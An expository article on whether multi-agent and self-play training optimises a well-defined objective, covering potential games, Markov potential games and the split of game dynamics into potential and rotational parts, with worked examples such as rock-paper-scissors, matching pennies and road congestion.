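# Whether multi-agent and self-play training has a well-defined objective to optimise

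## What it means for training to have an objective

Machine learning usually improves a model by optimisation. A developer picks a function that turns the model's behaviour into one number, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numerical weights that determine its behaviour) to improve that number. In multi-agent training, by contrast, several learners adjust their parameters at once, each to improve its own number, which depends on what the others do. In self-play, an agent trains against current or earlier versions of itself.

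Self-play can produce very strong players, but it is harder to state what, if anything, it optimises. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) traces the method from Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program through backgammon and Go to the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, where it helped to produce players of superhuman or grandmaster strength. Researchers have since used it to train language models as well (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*).

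### One learner and one loss

Write θ for a model's parameters and L(θ) for its loss, the number that training tries to lower. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeats a single step:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ), the gradient, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small step size. The function L determines the direction of every step and also measures progress, so a developer can plot its fall over time and compare any two models by their losses. Under a broad range of conditions, the process also settles at a local minimum, a point from which no small change lowers the loss. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) describes this guarantee as the foundation of deep learning.

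Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. When there is only one agent, it follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and collects rewards from an environment whose rules stay fixed. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, so a rising reward curve means a better policy.

### Players, payoffs and equilibria

Game theory provides terms for describing training with more than one learner. Each player in a game has a strategy, and the strategies together determine each player's payoff, a number that the player tries to increase. (A loss is the payoff with its sign reversed.) When the players are learning agents, their strategies are their policies. In a zero-sum game the payoffs always add up to zero, so with two players one gains exactly what the other loses. In a general-sum game the payoffs need not add up to a constant, and the players' interests can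 partly agree. In a symmetric game every player has the same strategies to choose from, and the payoffs depend only on which strategies are played, not on who plays them.

Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum and symmetric. The first number in each cell of the table is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0, 0 (draw) | −1, 1 (paper wins) | 1, −1 (rock wins) |
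| Paper | 1, −1 (paper wins) | 0, 0 (draw) | −1, 1 (scissors wins) |
| Scissors | −1, 1 (rock wins) | 1, −1 (scissors wins) | 0, 0 (draw) |

A best response is a strategy that earns the most against given, fixed opponents. Against someone who always plays rock, it is paper. A mixed strategy is one that chooses between actions at random. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly mixed, from which no player gains by changing its own alone. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each action with probability one third. Against this uniform mixture, every action wins, loses and draws equally often and so earns 0 on average, so neither player gains by switching. Against any other mixture, at least one action earns more than 0, so no other mixture can be part of an equilibrium.

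An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, a general-sum game, two prisoners separately choose whether to stay silent or to talk and implicate the other. In Murphy's version, both serve one year if both stay silent and three years if both talk. If only one talks, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. Each prisoner does better by talking, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to talk, even though both would prefer mutual silence.

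### How the single loss disappears

For any one learner, the other learners are part of the environment, so the environment changes whenever they update. An agent's reward can fall because the agent got worse or because its opponents got better, and the reward curve alone does not show which.

Merging all the rewards into one number gives the group a single objective when every agent receives the same reward. Murphy warns that such a number may be impossible to define in general-sum games. Adding up the payoffs of a zero-sum game doesn't help either, because the total is zero whatever the players do.

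In self-play, the training objective also changes as the agent learns, even though the rules stay the same and there is only one set of parameters to train. Suppose an agent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and trains against a frozen copy of itself. Against this copy, rock earns an average of 0, paper ¼ and scissors −¼, so training shifts the agent towards paper. Once the agent plays paper half the time and the others a quarter each, paper earns only 0 against a fresh copy, while scissors earns ¼.

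Each of these steps has a well-defined objective, the payoff against the current copy, but that objective changes from step to step. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes self-play as a procedure that poses and masters a sequence of objectives. The paper also points out that self-play assumes an agent able to beat its latest predecessor will beat all the earlier ones too. This assumption is false in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who moves from rock to paper to scissors beats its predecessor each time but then loses to the rock it started from.

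An objective that changes during training isn't a defect in itself. In *self-play*, the opponents get stronger as the agent does. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), agents that learned a card game by playing their current selves did better than agents trained only against Smart, a fixed hand-written opponent, even when tested against Smart. This is probably because, as the paper hypothesises, a single deterministic opponent keeps steering play into the same narrow part of the game.

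Self-play does lose the training curve as a measure of progress. Let φ(v, w) be the expected result of agent v against agent w in a symmetric zero-sum game, positive when v comes out ahead. Swapping the two agents reverses the sign, so φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). When both agents are the same, this gives φ(v, v) = −φ(v, v), so φ(v, v) = 0. If a draw counts as half a win, an agent's win rate against itself is therefore one half, however skilled it is.

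*PyTAG* (2024), a framework for training agents on tabletop games, reports self-play win rates close to 50% in most of its games and concludes that they give little insight into improvement. The win rate can even mislead when draws count as non-wins. In noughts and crosses, it fell to nearly zero as the agents got better, because competent players draw. A similar problem arises in generative adversarial networks, where a generator produces images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Letcher and colleagues point out that the two networks' losses are not useful guides to image quality.

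Developers therefore look for an external measure, usually the agent's performance against a set of fixed opponents. But the agent may learn to beat only those opponents. Hernandez and colleagues consider the ideal version, the expected reward over all possible opponents, and reject it as intractable in all but toy cases. It can be computed for rock-paper-scissors, but it is useless there because every strategy averages exactly 0 against an opponent equally likely to play each of the three actions.

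A more informative check is to save copies of the agent, called checkpoints, during training and play them all against each other. If training always produced a better agent, each checkpoint would beat every earlier one. Hernandez and colleagues ran this test on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a match lasts ten rounds and agents remember the last three, with 100 checkpoints per training method. Agents that trained only against their current selves learned to beat their immediate predecessors, but they alternated between winning and losing against older checkpoints. Agents that trained against their entire history came close to the pattern expected from steady improvement. The evidence is fairly weak, because the results come from single training runs with 30 simulated matches per pairing, which leaves an uncertainty of about 18 percentage points either way on a close contest. Hernandez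 and colleagues describe the runs as representative of many others.

Training against past versions and testing against a fixed pool of opponents are both in regular use. OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), played 80% of its training games against its latest parameters and 20% against past versions, so that it would not lose its ability to handle opponents it no longer faced. *ShuttleArena* (2026), on simulated badminton, tests its checkpoints against a fixed pool of opponents, with 200 rallies per pairing. It also summarises the results as one rating per checkpoint, which is calculated afterwards and not used in the training reward.

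### Four senses of "objective"

When training has one learner and one loss, several properties occur together, and people use "the objective" to refer to all of them. Multi-agent training can have some of these properties without the others.

In the most demanding sense, the gradient sense, training has an objective if the combined updates of all the learners are the gradient of one function. Training is then ordinary gradient descent on that function, even if nobody wrote it down. Letcher and colleagues take the gradient of each player's loss with respect to that player's own parameters and collect these gradients into one vector, the simultaneous gradient. They see no reason to expect that this vector is, in general, the gradient of any function.

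Rock-paper-scissors has no exact potential function, which is a single function whose gradient with respect to each player's strategy matches the gradient of that player's own payoff. Suppose the row player starts on rock and the column player on scissors, and whoever is losing switches to the winning reply. The column player moves to paper, the row player to scissors, the column player to rock, the row player to paper, the column player to scissors, and the row player back to rock. Each switch raises the switching player's payoff by 2, so an exact potential function would also have to rise by 2 each time. After six switches it would be 12 above its starting value, which is impossible because both players are back where they began.

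In the progress sense, training has an objective if some function of the learners' parameters improves at every step until the process stops, even if the updates don't follow that function's gradient. Training then cannot cycle, because returning to earlier parameters would return the function to an earlier, worse value.

Whether the progress sense applies depends on the learning rule as well as the game. Letcher and colleagues give a minimal zero-sum example for plain gradient steps, in which one player controls a number x and has loss xy, while the other controls y and has loss −xy. With infinitesimally small steps, the pair (x, y) circles the equilibrium at (0, 0) without ever getting closer. In rock-paper-scissors, the players' strategies circle the uniform mixture in the same way, as long as no action's probability reaches zero.

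Other rules do better on the same game. In fictitious play, each player best-responds to the average of its opponent's past play, and in finite two-player zero-sum games the averages approach an equilibrium, though they need not improve at every step. Magnetic mirror descent, a modified policy-gradient method, adds a penalty for straying from a fixed reference strategy. Murphy reports a proof that, with a uniform reference, it converges exponentially fast to a softened equilibrium in which players also value randomness. For rock-paper-scissors, the softened equilibrium is the uniform mixture, so with suitable settings the distance to that mixture keeps shrinking during training.

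The ranking sense concerns the agents, not the updates, and holds if each agent can be given a single score such that the scores predict who beats whom. The strict form, in Balduzzi and colleagues, requires a rating function f with φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w); the Elo ratings used in chess apply a related idea to win probabilities. When such a function exists, an agent that improves against one opponent improves against all of them, so training against any opponent favours the same best agent. Rock-paper-scissors has no such function, because paper would need a higher score than rock, scissors than paper, and rock than scissors. The only even-handed choice is to give all three the same score, which predicts even matches when the winner is certain. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the game as its classical example of a non-transitive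 contest, in which A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C.

In the last sense, the target sense, training has an objective if there is a defined end point and a measure of how far the learners are from it. In rock-paper-scissors, the end point is the uniform mixture, and the measure can be exploitability, the total that the players would gain if each switched to a best response. Two players who both always play rock could each gain 1 by switching to paper, so their exploitability is 2. At the uniform mixture it is 0. Having a target doesn't guarantee that a given training method will reach it, and the prisoner's dilemma shows that reaching it may be undesirable.

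Whether a training run counts as making progress can depend on which sense of "objective" is used. Hernandez and colleagues trained some agents only against their current selves, and these agents cycled without making progress in the ranking sense. The researchers also compared whole populations of checkpoints, letting each side pick the best mixture from its own population. On that measure, the cycling agents did as well as those from every other method, and early in training they were ahead. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that this was because the agents had quickly passed through rock, paper and scissors, the only strategies the target mixture needs.

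## Potential functions: when many learners climb one function

Many games have an exact potential function, though rock-paper-scissors does not. In games that have one, learners that each pursue only their own payoff together climb a single function, even though no learner computes it. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the theory of these "potential games" in 1996.

### Exact, weighted and ordinal potentials

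Call a choice of one strategy for every player a profile, and write u_i(s) for player i's payoff at profile s. An exact potential function Φ gives each profile a number. Whenever a single player i changes its strategy and so turns s into s′, the function satisfies

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = u_i(s′) − u_i(s)

The same Φ has to work for every player. A weighted potential relaxes the exact match between Φ and payoffs by giving each player a fixed positive weight w_i, so that when a player deviates, the change in Φ equals w_i times the change in that player's payoff. For example, suppose two players always earn the same amount, but one counts it in dollars and the other in cents. No exact potential fits both, but a weighted one does, because the weights convert both payoffs to the same unit. An ordinal potential only requires that Φ rise exactly when the deviating player's payoff rises.

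A finite game with a potential of any of these kinds has a pure equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. The profile where Φ is highest is such an equilibrium, because a player who gained by deviating from it would raise Φ above its maximum.

The players can also find an equilibrium without coordination by taking turns, each switching to any strategy that raises its own payoff. Every switch raises Φ, so no profile can occur twice, and since there are only finitely many profiles, the switching must end. It can end only at an equilibrium. Conversely, if every such sequence of improvements in a finite game ends, some function rises with each improvement. The finiteness argument limits the number of switches only by the number of profiles, which is 1,024 for ten players with two strategies each and about 10³⁰ for a hundred such players.

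It matters whether learners take turns. Suppose two drivers each choose between two identical roads, and a road takes 10 minutes with one car and 20 with two. If both start on the same road, either would save 10 minutes by switching alone. But if both switch at once, they meet again on the other road, and they can keep switching forever.

Learners that take small gradient steps can safely update at the same time. With an exact potential, the players' combined update is a step of gradient ascent on Φ, so training has an objective in the gradient sense. A weighted potential multiplies each player's part of the gradient by a positive constant, as if the players had different learning rates, and Φ still rises if the steps are small enough. An ordinal potential guarantees less, since it may hold for pure strategies but fail for mixed ones, where expected payoffs depend on the sizes of the gains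 as well as their direction.

### Testing for an exact potential

The six-step loop in rock-paper-scissors ruled out an exact potential because the deviators' gains around it did not sum to zero. Monderer and Shapley proved that in a finite game it is enough to check four-step loops in which only two players move. The first player switches strategy, then the second switches, then the first switches back, then the second switches back. If the deviators' gains sum to zero around every such loop, the game has an exact potential. We can construct this potential, Φ, by setting it to 0 at any one profile and adding up the deviators' gains along a path from there to each of the others.

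Matching pennies fails the test. Two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins 1 from the opponent if the sides agree and loses 1 if they differ. The loop below starts with both players showing heads.

| Change | Deviator's payoff before | Deviator's payoff after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent switches to tails | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Matcher switches to tails | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Opponent switches back to heads | −1 | 1 | 2 |
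| Matcher switches back to heads | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The gains sum to 8 rather than zero, so matching pennies has no exact potential. A two-player zero-sum game has one only when each player's payoff is the sum of two terms, one depending only on the first player's choice and the other only on the second's.

Few games have an exact potential unless their structure forces it. The dimension counts in *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) imply that a two-player game with h strategies per player must satisfy (h − 1)² independent equations to have one. That is one equation on eight payoffs when each player has two strategies, and 81 equations on 200 payoffs when each has ten. Payoffs drawn at random would almost certainly violate some of those 81.

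Potential functions are still useful for games that only approximately have one. Candogan and colleagues show that if every payoff in a game is within ε of the corresponding payoff in some potential game, then no player of the original game can gain more than 2ε by deviating from any equilibrium of the potential game.

Sandholm's *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (2009) gives a different test for whether a game has an exact potential. It splits the game into components, one for each possible set of "active" players, who alone affect payoffs in that component. The game has an exact potential if and only if, in every component, all the active players have identical payoffs. The potential is then the sum of those shared payoffs. Matching pennies has no exact potential because, in the component where both players are active, each player's payoff is the negative of the other's.

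For learners with continuous parameters, such as neural networks, the test uses the Jacobian of the simultaneous gradient, a matrix of derivatives that records how each entry of that gradient changes with each parameter. Letcher and colleagues define a potential game as one whose Jacobian is symmetric at every point. If the simultaneous gradient is the gradient of some function f, its Jacobian is the matrix of f's second derivatives, which is symmetric because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Conversely, if the Jacobian is symmetric everywhere, such an f exists, provided the parameters can take any real values and the losses are smooth. Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *On the Decomposition of Differential Game*, confirm that games that meet this condition are exact potential games in Monderer and Shapley's sense.

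The circling game with losses xy and −xy fails this test. Its simultaneous gradient is (y, −x). The first entry changes at rate 1 as y changes, and the second changes at rate −1 as x changes, so the Jacobian isn't symmetric and no single function has this gradient.

Suppose the player who controls x has loss x² + xy + y³ and the player who controls y has loss y² + xy − 5x. The simultaneous gradient is (2x + y, 2y + x). Both cross-rates are 1, so the game has a potential function, f = x² + xy + y², which the players jointly descend. The terms y³ and −5x don't appear in f because each is in the loss of the player who can't change it.

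The test depends on the scale of each player's loss. If the two players' losses are xy and 2xy, the cross-rates are 1 and 2, so the game fails the test even though it has a weighted potential. Halving the second player's learning rate makes the combined update a true gradient.

A network with a million parameters has a Jacobian J with a trillion entries, too many to write out, but its symmetry can be tested without building it. If J is symmetric, then u·Jv = v·Ju for any two directions u and v, and automatic differentiation can compute Jv and Ju directly. Letcher and colleagues use two products of this general kind in their own training method, and computing them takes as much computation as two iterations of backpropagation. A single clear mismatch between u·Jv and v·Ju rules out an exact potential. Agreement at a few sampled points is much weaker evidence, because the condition has to hold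 everywhere.

### Shared rewards and shared roads

The simplest games that pass are those in which every player receives the same reward. The reward itself is then an exact potential.

In other exact potential games, player i's payoff is Φ plus a term that depends only on what the other players do. Player i can't influence this term, often called a dummy term, so it doesn't affect their choices. As Candogan and colleagues explain, a potential game therefore has the same equilibria as a game in which every player's payoff is Φ. Game theory's standard learning processes, including fictitious play and repeated best responses, also converge in potential games.

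Congestion games are the classic example with separate payoffs. Players choose among resources, such as roads, and the delay on each depends on how many players use it. Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that every such game has an exact potential. Monderer and Shapley later proved the reverse, that every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to some congestion game.

Suppose four drivers choose between a town road and a motorway. The town road takes 10 minutes per car on it, so three cars take 30 minutes each. The motorway always takes 45 minutes. Rosenthal's potential is the sum, over both roads, of the delay with one car, the delay with two cars, and so on up to the number of cars now on that road. With three cars on the town road and one on the motorway, the potential is (10 + 20 + 30) + 45 = 105.

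| Drivers on the town road | Time on the town road | Time on the motorway | Potential | Total time for all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 45 | 180 | 180 |
| 1 | 10 | 45 | 145 | 145 |
| 2 | 20 | 45 | 120 | 130 |
| 3 | 30 | 45 | 105 | 135 |
| 4 | 40 | – | 100 | 160 |

Drivers want less delay, so here the potential falls when a driver cuts their own delay (its negative is the potential for payoffs). The first driver to leave the motorway goes from 45 minutes to 10, and the potential falls by the same 35. The next three save 25, 15 and 5 minutes, and the potential falls by the same amounts. The changes match because a driver who switches roads removes the last term from one road's sum, which is their old delay, and adds a new last term to the other's, which is their new delay. The change in potential does not include the effect on other drivers' delays.

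The construction assumes that all drivers are alike. If a truck slows a road more than a motorcycle does, a potential function may not exist, and some games of this kind have no pure equilibrium.

### Markov potential games

In reinforcement learning, agents usually make many decisions, and early ones affect the situations they face later. A Markov game models this with a set of states. In each state, the agents choose actions, which determine their immediate rewards and the probabilities of moving to each next state. An agent's value is its expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

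*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) extends the definition to Markov games. An agent's strategy is now its whole policy, covering every state. A Markov game is a Markov potential game if, for each starting state, there is a function Φ of all the agents' policies that changes by exactly as much as an agent's value whenever only that agent changes its policy.

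Finding a potential for the immediate rewards in each state and adding these up over time does not always give such a function. Leonardos and colleagues show this with an example in which agent A earns 2 per step in state 0 and nothing in state 1, while agent B earns nothing in state 0 and 2 in state 1. The rewards in each state are constant whatever the agents do, so each state on its own trivially has a potential. But each agent picks 0 or 1 at every step, and the state changes when their picks differ. In state 0, A wants the picks to match and B wants them to differ, so they are in effect playing matching pennies over which state comes next.

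The four-step test shows that the trouble comes from how the agents' picks affect future rewards. Suppose that both agents always pick 0 in state 1, so that play stays there once it arrives, and vary only their picks in state 0. If the picks match, play stays in state 0, and A's value is 2/(1 − γ) while B's is 0. If they differ, A earns 2 once and B's value is 2γ/(1 − γ). At each step around the loop, the agent that switches gains 2γ/(1 − γ), so the total is 8γ/(1 − γ). This is 72 when γ = 0.9 and zero when γ = 0, because the agents then ignore future rewards.

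An exact potential may not exist even when agents broadly want to cooperate. Leonardos and colleagues give a second example, in which two agents play a coordination game at the main state and remain there only if both choose a particular action. Within that state, each agent's reward is a shared potential plus a dummy term that the agent can't influence. But each agent's policy affects how long play remains in the state, and hence how many times the agent collects the dummy term. Over the whole game the term is no longer a dummy, and no exact potential exists, although the paper reports that an ordinal one does.

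Conversely, a Markov potential game can contain a zero-sum state. This can happen, for example, if each agent receives the other's reward from that state one step later, scaled up to cancel the discount. Both agents then earn the same discounted total over the two steps.

If every state has a potential, either of two conditions makes the whole game a Markov potential game:

- The agents' actions do not affect the transitions between states.
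- The actions do affect the transitions, but no agent can change the discounted total of its own dummy terms by changing its policy. This holds when the dummy terms are constant, and so in particular when all agents share the same reward.

In the paper's main theorem, each agent independently uses policy gradient to raise its own value. With exact gradients, the agents reach an ε-Nash policy, from which no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy, within a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². If they estimate gradients from sampled play and keep some random exploration, the bound is proportional to 1/ε⁶. Halving ε therefore multiplies the bound by 4 with exact gradients and by 64 with estimated ones.

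The proof for exact gradients treats the agents' separate updates as gradient ascent on Φ, since Φ has the same gradients as the agents' own values. The paper shows that the slope of Φ can't change too abruptly, so a small enough step always raises Φ unless the agents are at a point where no small change helps. Φ has an upper limit, so the steps must eventually become very small. With the other agents' policies fixed, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, in which a policy that no small change can improve is a best one. A point where Φ stops rising is therefore an equilibrium.

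The bound on the number of steps grows in proportion to the numbers of agents, states and actions, and to 1/(1 − γ)⁵. For eight agents with two states, four actions and γ = 0.99, it is about 10¹⁵ steps for an error of 0.1, even with the remaining problem-dependent constants set to 1. The result guarantees only that some policy reached during training is approximately an equilibrium, which may not be the last one. It also holds for weighted potentials, with adjusted constants. For ordinal potentials, Leonardos and colleagues show convergence in the limit if Φ is differentiable, but they give no rate.

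Their experiment uses a game of that size. Eight agents choose among four locations, and each earns more when more agents choose the same location. If more than four pick the same one, the game moves to a "distancing" state with much lower rewards, and it returns only when no location holds more than two agents. In all ten runs, with equal learning rates and again with unequal ones, the agents learned to split evenly between the two best locations and to spread out when they needed to leave the distancing state. They learned this with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, though the theorem requires about 10⁻⁸. At 10⁻³, training no longer converged reliably. Transitions in this game depend on the agents' actions, so the simpler of the two sufficient conditions doesn't cover it.

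Later papers extend the guarantees. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) notes that plain policy gradient can be very slow. It proves that a variant, which rescales each step according to how much the policy changes, converges to equilibrium policies with a small fixed step size, though only in the limit. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) uses function approximation for games with too many states to handle one by one.

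According to *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026), researchers have also proved convergence when agents maximise their long-run average reward, and have developed a method for games with constraints. The paper itself studies a looser class of games, in which the change in the potential only has to match the deviating agent's gain to within an error α. This class matters in practice because dependence on future states easily destroys an exact potential.

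### Why a rising potential can mean falling welfare

In the road example, every self-interested switch lowers the potential, but the last two drivers to leave the motorway increase the four drivers' total travel time. The total is lowest, at 130 minutes, with two drivers on each road. In the only equilibrium, all four take the town road, and the total is 160 minutes.

The prisoner's dilemma is a more extreme case. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. If Φ is 0 at mutual cooperation, it rises to 2 when the first player defects and gains 5 − 3 = 2. It rises to 3 when the other player also defects and gains 1 − 0 = 1. If the players then return to cooperating in the same order, their gains are −1 and −2. The four gains sum to zero, so the game has an exact potential.

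| Outcome | Payoffs | Potential | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 0 | 6 |
| One cooperates, one defects | 0, 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 3 | 2 |

Independent learners in this game have a well-defined function to climb, and gradient ascent on it takes them, as the theory predicts, to the outcome with the lowest total payoff.

The dummy terms explain why. Each player's payoff equals Φ plus 3 if the other player cooperates, or Φ minus 2 if the other defects. All the benefit of cooperation is in a term that the player receiving it doesn't control, so it never appears in that player's gradient. If the designers removed these terms and paid both players Φ, the learners would behave the same way and end at the same profile, but mutual defection would now be the best outcome for both.

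Candogan and colleagues prove a more general version of this. By changing only the payoff terms that a player's own choice can't affect, one can make a game's equilibria coincide with its Pareto-optimal profiles, where no change would help one player without hurting another. A potential therefore shows where learners will go, but it leaves out parts of the payoffs that affect whether that outcome is good for them.

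The price of anarchy measures how bad this can get by dividing the total cost at the worst equilibrium by the lowest possible total cost. In the road example it is 160/130, or about 1.23. Game theorists have tight bounds on it for many congestion games. Leonardos and colleagues left open the question of how to bound it for Markov potential games, and *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (2022) gives guarantees for one common form of policy gradient.

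### Shared reward still leaves more than one place to stop

When all players receive the same reward, raising the potential raises everyone's payoff, so the potential no longer conflicts with welfare. Training can still settle on a poor solution. Suppose two agents earn 10 each if both choose left, 5 each if both choose right, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing right is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to left alone earns nothing instead of 5.

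If the agents choose left with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is 10pq + 5(1 − p)(1 − q), and its slope with respect to p is 15q − 5. Under gradient ascent, the first agent therefore shifts towards left only if the second already chooses it more than a third of the time, and the same is true of the second agent. When both start below one third, training drives them to the worse solution. The convergence theorem for Markov potential games has the same limitation. As Leonardos and colleagues note, it guarantees that training reaches a point where Φ stops rising, but not that this point is the highest.

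Even agents that maximise their shared reward may fail with a new partner. Suppose two agents must pass each other in a corridor and earn 1 each if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. If developers train many pairs separately from random starting points, about half will learn each convention, and every pair will end training with the maximum reward. But agents from different pairs, matched at random, will collide about half the time. The shared reward is a good objective for each pair as a unit, but it doesn't measure how well either agent will do with anyone else.

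## Games whose gradients circulate

Some games have no potential function but have dynamics simple enough to solve by hand. The smallest example is the circling game, in which one player controls x and has loss xy, and the other controls y and has loss −xy.

### Gradient descent on the circling game

The simultaneous gradient is (y, −x). Each player moves against its own entry, so x changes at rate −y and y changes at rate x. The squared distance from the equilibrium at (0, 0), x² + y², then changes at rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, so the pair (x, y) circles at a constant distance when the steps are infinitesimal.

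Actual training takes steps of some finite size η:

x_new = x − ηy

y_new = y + ηx

If we square both lines and add them, the cross terms cancel and leave x_new² + y_new² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²). With η = 0.1, the squared distance from the origin grows by 1% a step. After 100 steps, or about one and a half laps, the distance is 1.64 times its starting value. A smaller step size slows this outward spiral but doesn't stop it. The distance grows by about 37% a lap when η = 0.1 and by about 3% a lap when η = 0.01.

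Taking turns stops the outward drift but doesn't make the players converge to the equilibrium. If the player who controls y sees the new x before moving, the quantity x² − ηxy + y² stays exactly constant, so for small η the pair (x, y) stays on a slightly tilted oval.

### Splitting the Jacobian

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, separated the part of a game's dynamics that behaves like ordinary descent from the part that rotates. Letcher and colleagues published a fuller version the next year. Write ξ for the simultaneous gradient, J for its Jacobian, and Jᵀ for J with its rows and columns swapped. Then J = S + A, where

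S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and A = (J − Jᵀ)/2

Swapping rows and columns leaves S unchanged, so S is symmetric, and it reverses the sign of A, so A is antisymmetric. In a game with an exact potential, A is zero everywhere. In the circling game S is zero everywhere, and J consists only of A:

| | Change in x | Change in y |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the first entry of ξ | 0 | 1 |
| Effect on the second entry of ξ | −1 | 0 |

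Letcher and colleagues call a game Hamiltonian when S is zero everywhere. The name comes from physics, where the Hamiltonian of a closed system is its total energy, which stays constant as the system moves. The corresponding quantity in a Hamiltonian game is

H = ½‖ξ‖²

or half the squared length of the simultaneous gradient. To see why it is constant, note that the gradient of H is Jᵀξ in any game, and so Aᵀξ when S is zero. An antisymmetric matrix turns every vector into one at right angles to it (or into zero). Training moves along −ξ, which is therefore at right angles to the gradient of H, and H neither rises nor falls. In the circling game H is ½(x² + y²), which is why the paths are circles.

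Hamiltonian games are rare because if J is antisymmetric at every point, each entry of ξ must be a linear function of the parameters plus a constant, which isn't true of games between neural networks. The split is useful mainly because games in general mix the two kinds of behaviour, in proportions that vary from point to point.

Hamiltonian games are also easy to confuse with zero-sum games. The two classes coincide for two players with unconstrained parameters and losses like xy, which are linear in each player's parameters, but not in general. Suppose the player who controls x has loss x² + y² and the player who controls y has loss −(x² + y²). This game is zero-sum, yet its simultaneous gradient, (2x, −2y), is the gradient of x² − y², so the game has an exact potential and training does not cycle. Training does not converge either, because the potential has no minimum and y grows without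 bound. With many players, the zero-sum property is even less informative. Letcher and colleagues point out that any game becomes zero-sum if we add a player whose loss is minus the sum of the other players' losses.

### Convergence without a potential

Suppose each player's loss in the circling game also includes a penalty for moving its own number away from zero, so that the losses are x²/2 + xy and y²/2 − xy. The simultaneous gradient is (x + y, y − x). The cross-rates are 1 and −1. Because they differ, the game has no exact potential, and because no positive weights can make them equal, it has no weighted potential either.

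The squared distance from the equilibrium now changes at rate

−2x(x + y) − 2y(y − x) = −2(x² + y²)

This is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium, so the pair spirals inward from any starting point. With η = 0.1, the squared distance falls by 18% a step.

A Lyapunov function is a function that falls along every path of a learning process until the process reaches its resting set. The squared distance is a Lyapunov function here, so training on this game has an objective in the progress sense, though not in the gradient sense. Training does not necessarily cycle when a game has no potential function.

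The Lyapunov function depends on the learning rule, though. Suppose the same two players take turns jumping to their best responses, which are x = −y for one and y = x for the other. Starting from (1, 1), they move to (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and back to (1, 1), and they repeat this cycle forever. Each jump lowers the jumping player's loss by 2, so the game does not have even an ordinal potential. With small gradient steps, the same players converge to the equilibrium.

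Under gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, H changes at the rate −ξ·Sξ in any game. A drops out of the expression, so S determines whether H falls. If ξ·Sξ is positive whenever ξ isn't zero, H falls throughout training, however strong the rotation.

Rotation still matters when steps have a finite size. Letcher and colleagues tested losses of x²/2 + 10xy and y²/2 − 10xy, which combine a weak pull towards the equilibrium with a strong rotation. Each step at learning rate η multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − 2η + 101η², which is below 1 only when η is less than about 0.02. The squared distance falls by 1% a step at η = 0.01, grows by 4% at 0.032 and grows by 81% at 0.1. In their runs at these three learning rates, gradient descent converged extremely slowly, diverged slowly and diverged rapidly, respectively. A developer who saw only the two divergent runs might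 wrongly conclude that the game had no reachable equilibrium, when the steps were too large.

### Potential and harmonic parts of a finite game

Candogan and colleagues developed a similar decomposition for finite games, in which players choose from a list of strategies. They represent the game as a network. Each profile is a point, a link joins any two profiles that differ in one player's strategy, and the number on the link is the deviating player's gain. Any finite game is then the sum of three games:

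- In the non-strategic part, no player's own choice affects its payoff, so every link carries a gain of zero. This part consists of the dummy terms from the theory of potential games.
- In the potential part, the gains are differences in the value of a single function.
- In the harmonic part, the gains from all the possible deviations at any one profile add up to zero.

Matching pennies is harmonic. At every profile, one player would gain 2 by switching and the other would lose 2. Rock-paper-scissors is harmonic too.

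We can mix the two kinds of game by paying both players of matching pennies a bonus b for showing heads. Suppose both start on heads. The opponent switches to tails, then the matcher does, and then they switch back in the same order. The player who switches gains 2 − b, 2 − b, 2 + b and 2 + b in turn. When two players have two strategies each, the harmonic part is the average gain around the loop, which here is 2 for each switch. The remaining gains are −b, −b, b and b, which sum to zero and are the changes in a potential equal to b times the number of heads.

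With a bonus of 1, all four gains are positive, so at every profile some player would gain by switching, and the game has no pure equilibrium. With a bonus of 3, the first two gains are negative and both players showing heads is an equilibrium. The harmonic part is the same in both games, and an equilibrium appears once the potential part is large enough to outweigh it.

Candogan and colleagues prove that harmonic games, unlike potential games, almost never have a pure equilibrium, but that they always have an equilibrium in which every player chooses uniformly at random.

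Candogan and colleagues' decomposition divides the payoffs, so each part is a complete game. The Jacobian split divides a matrix separately at each point, and the pieces from different points need not together define a potential game and a Hamiltonian game.

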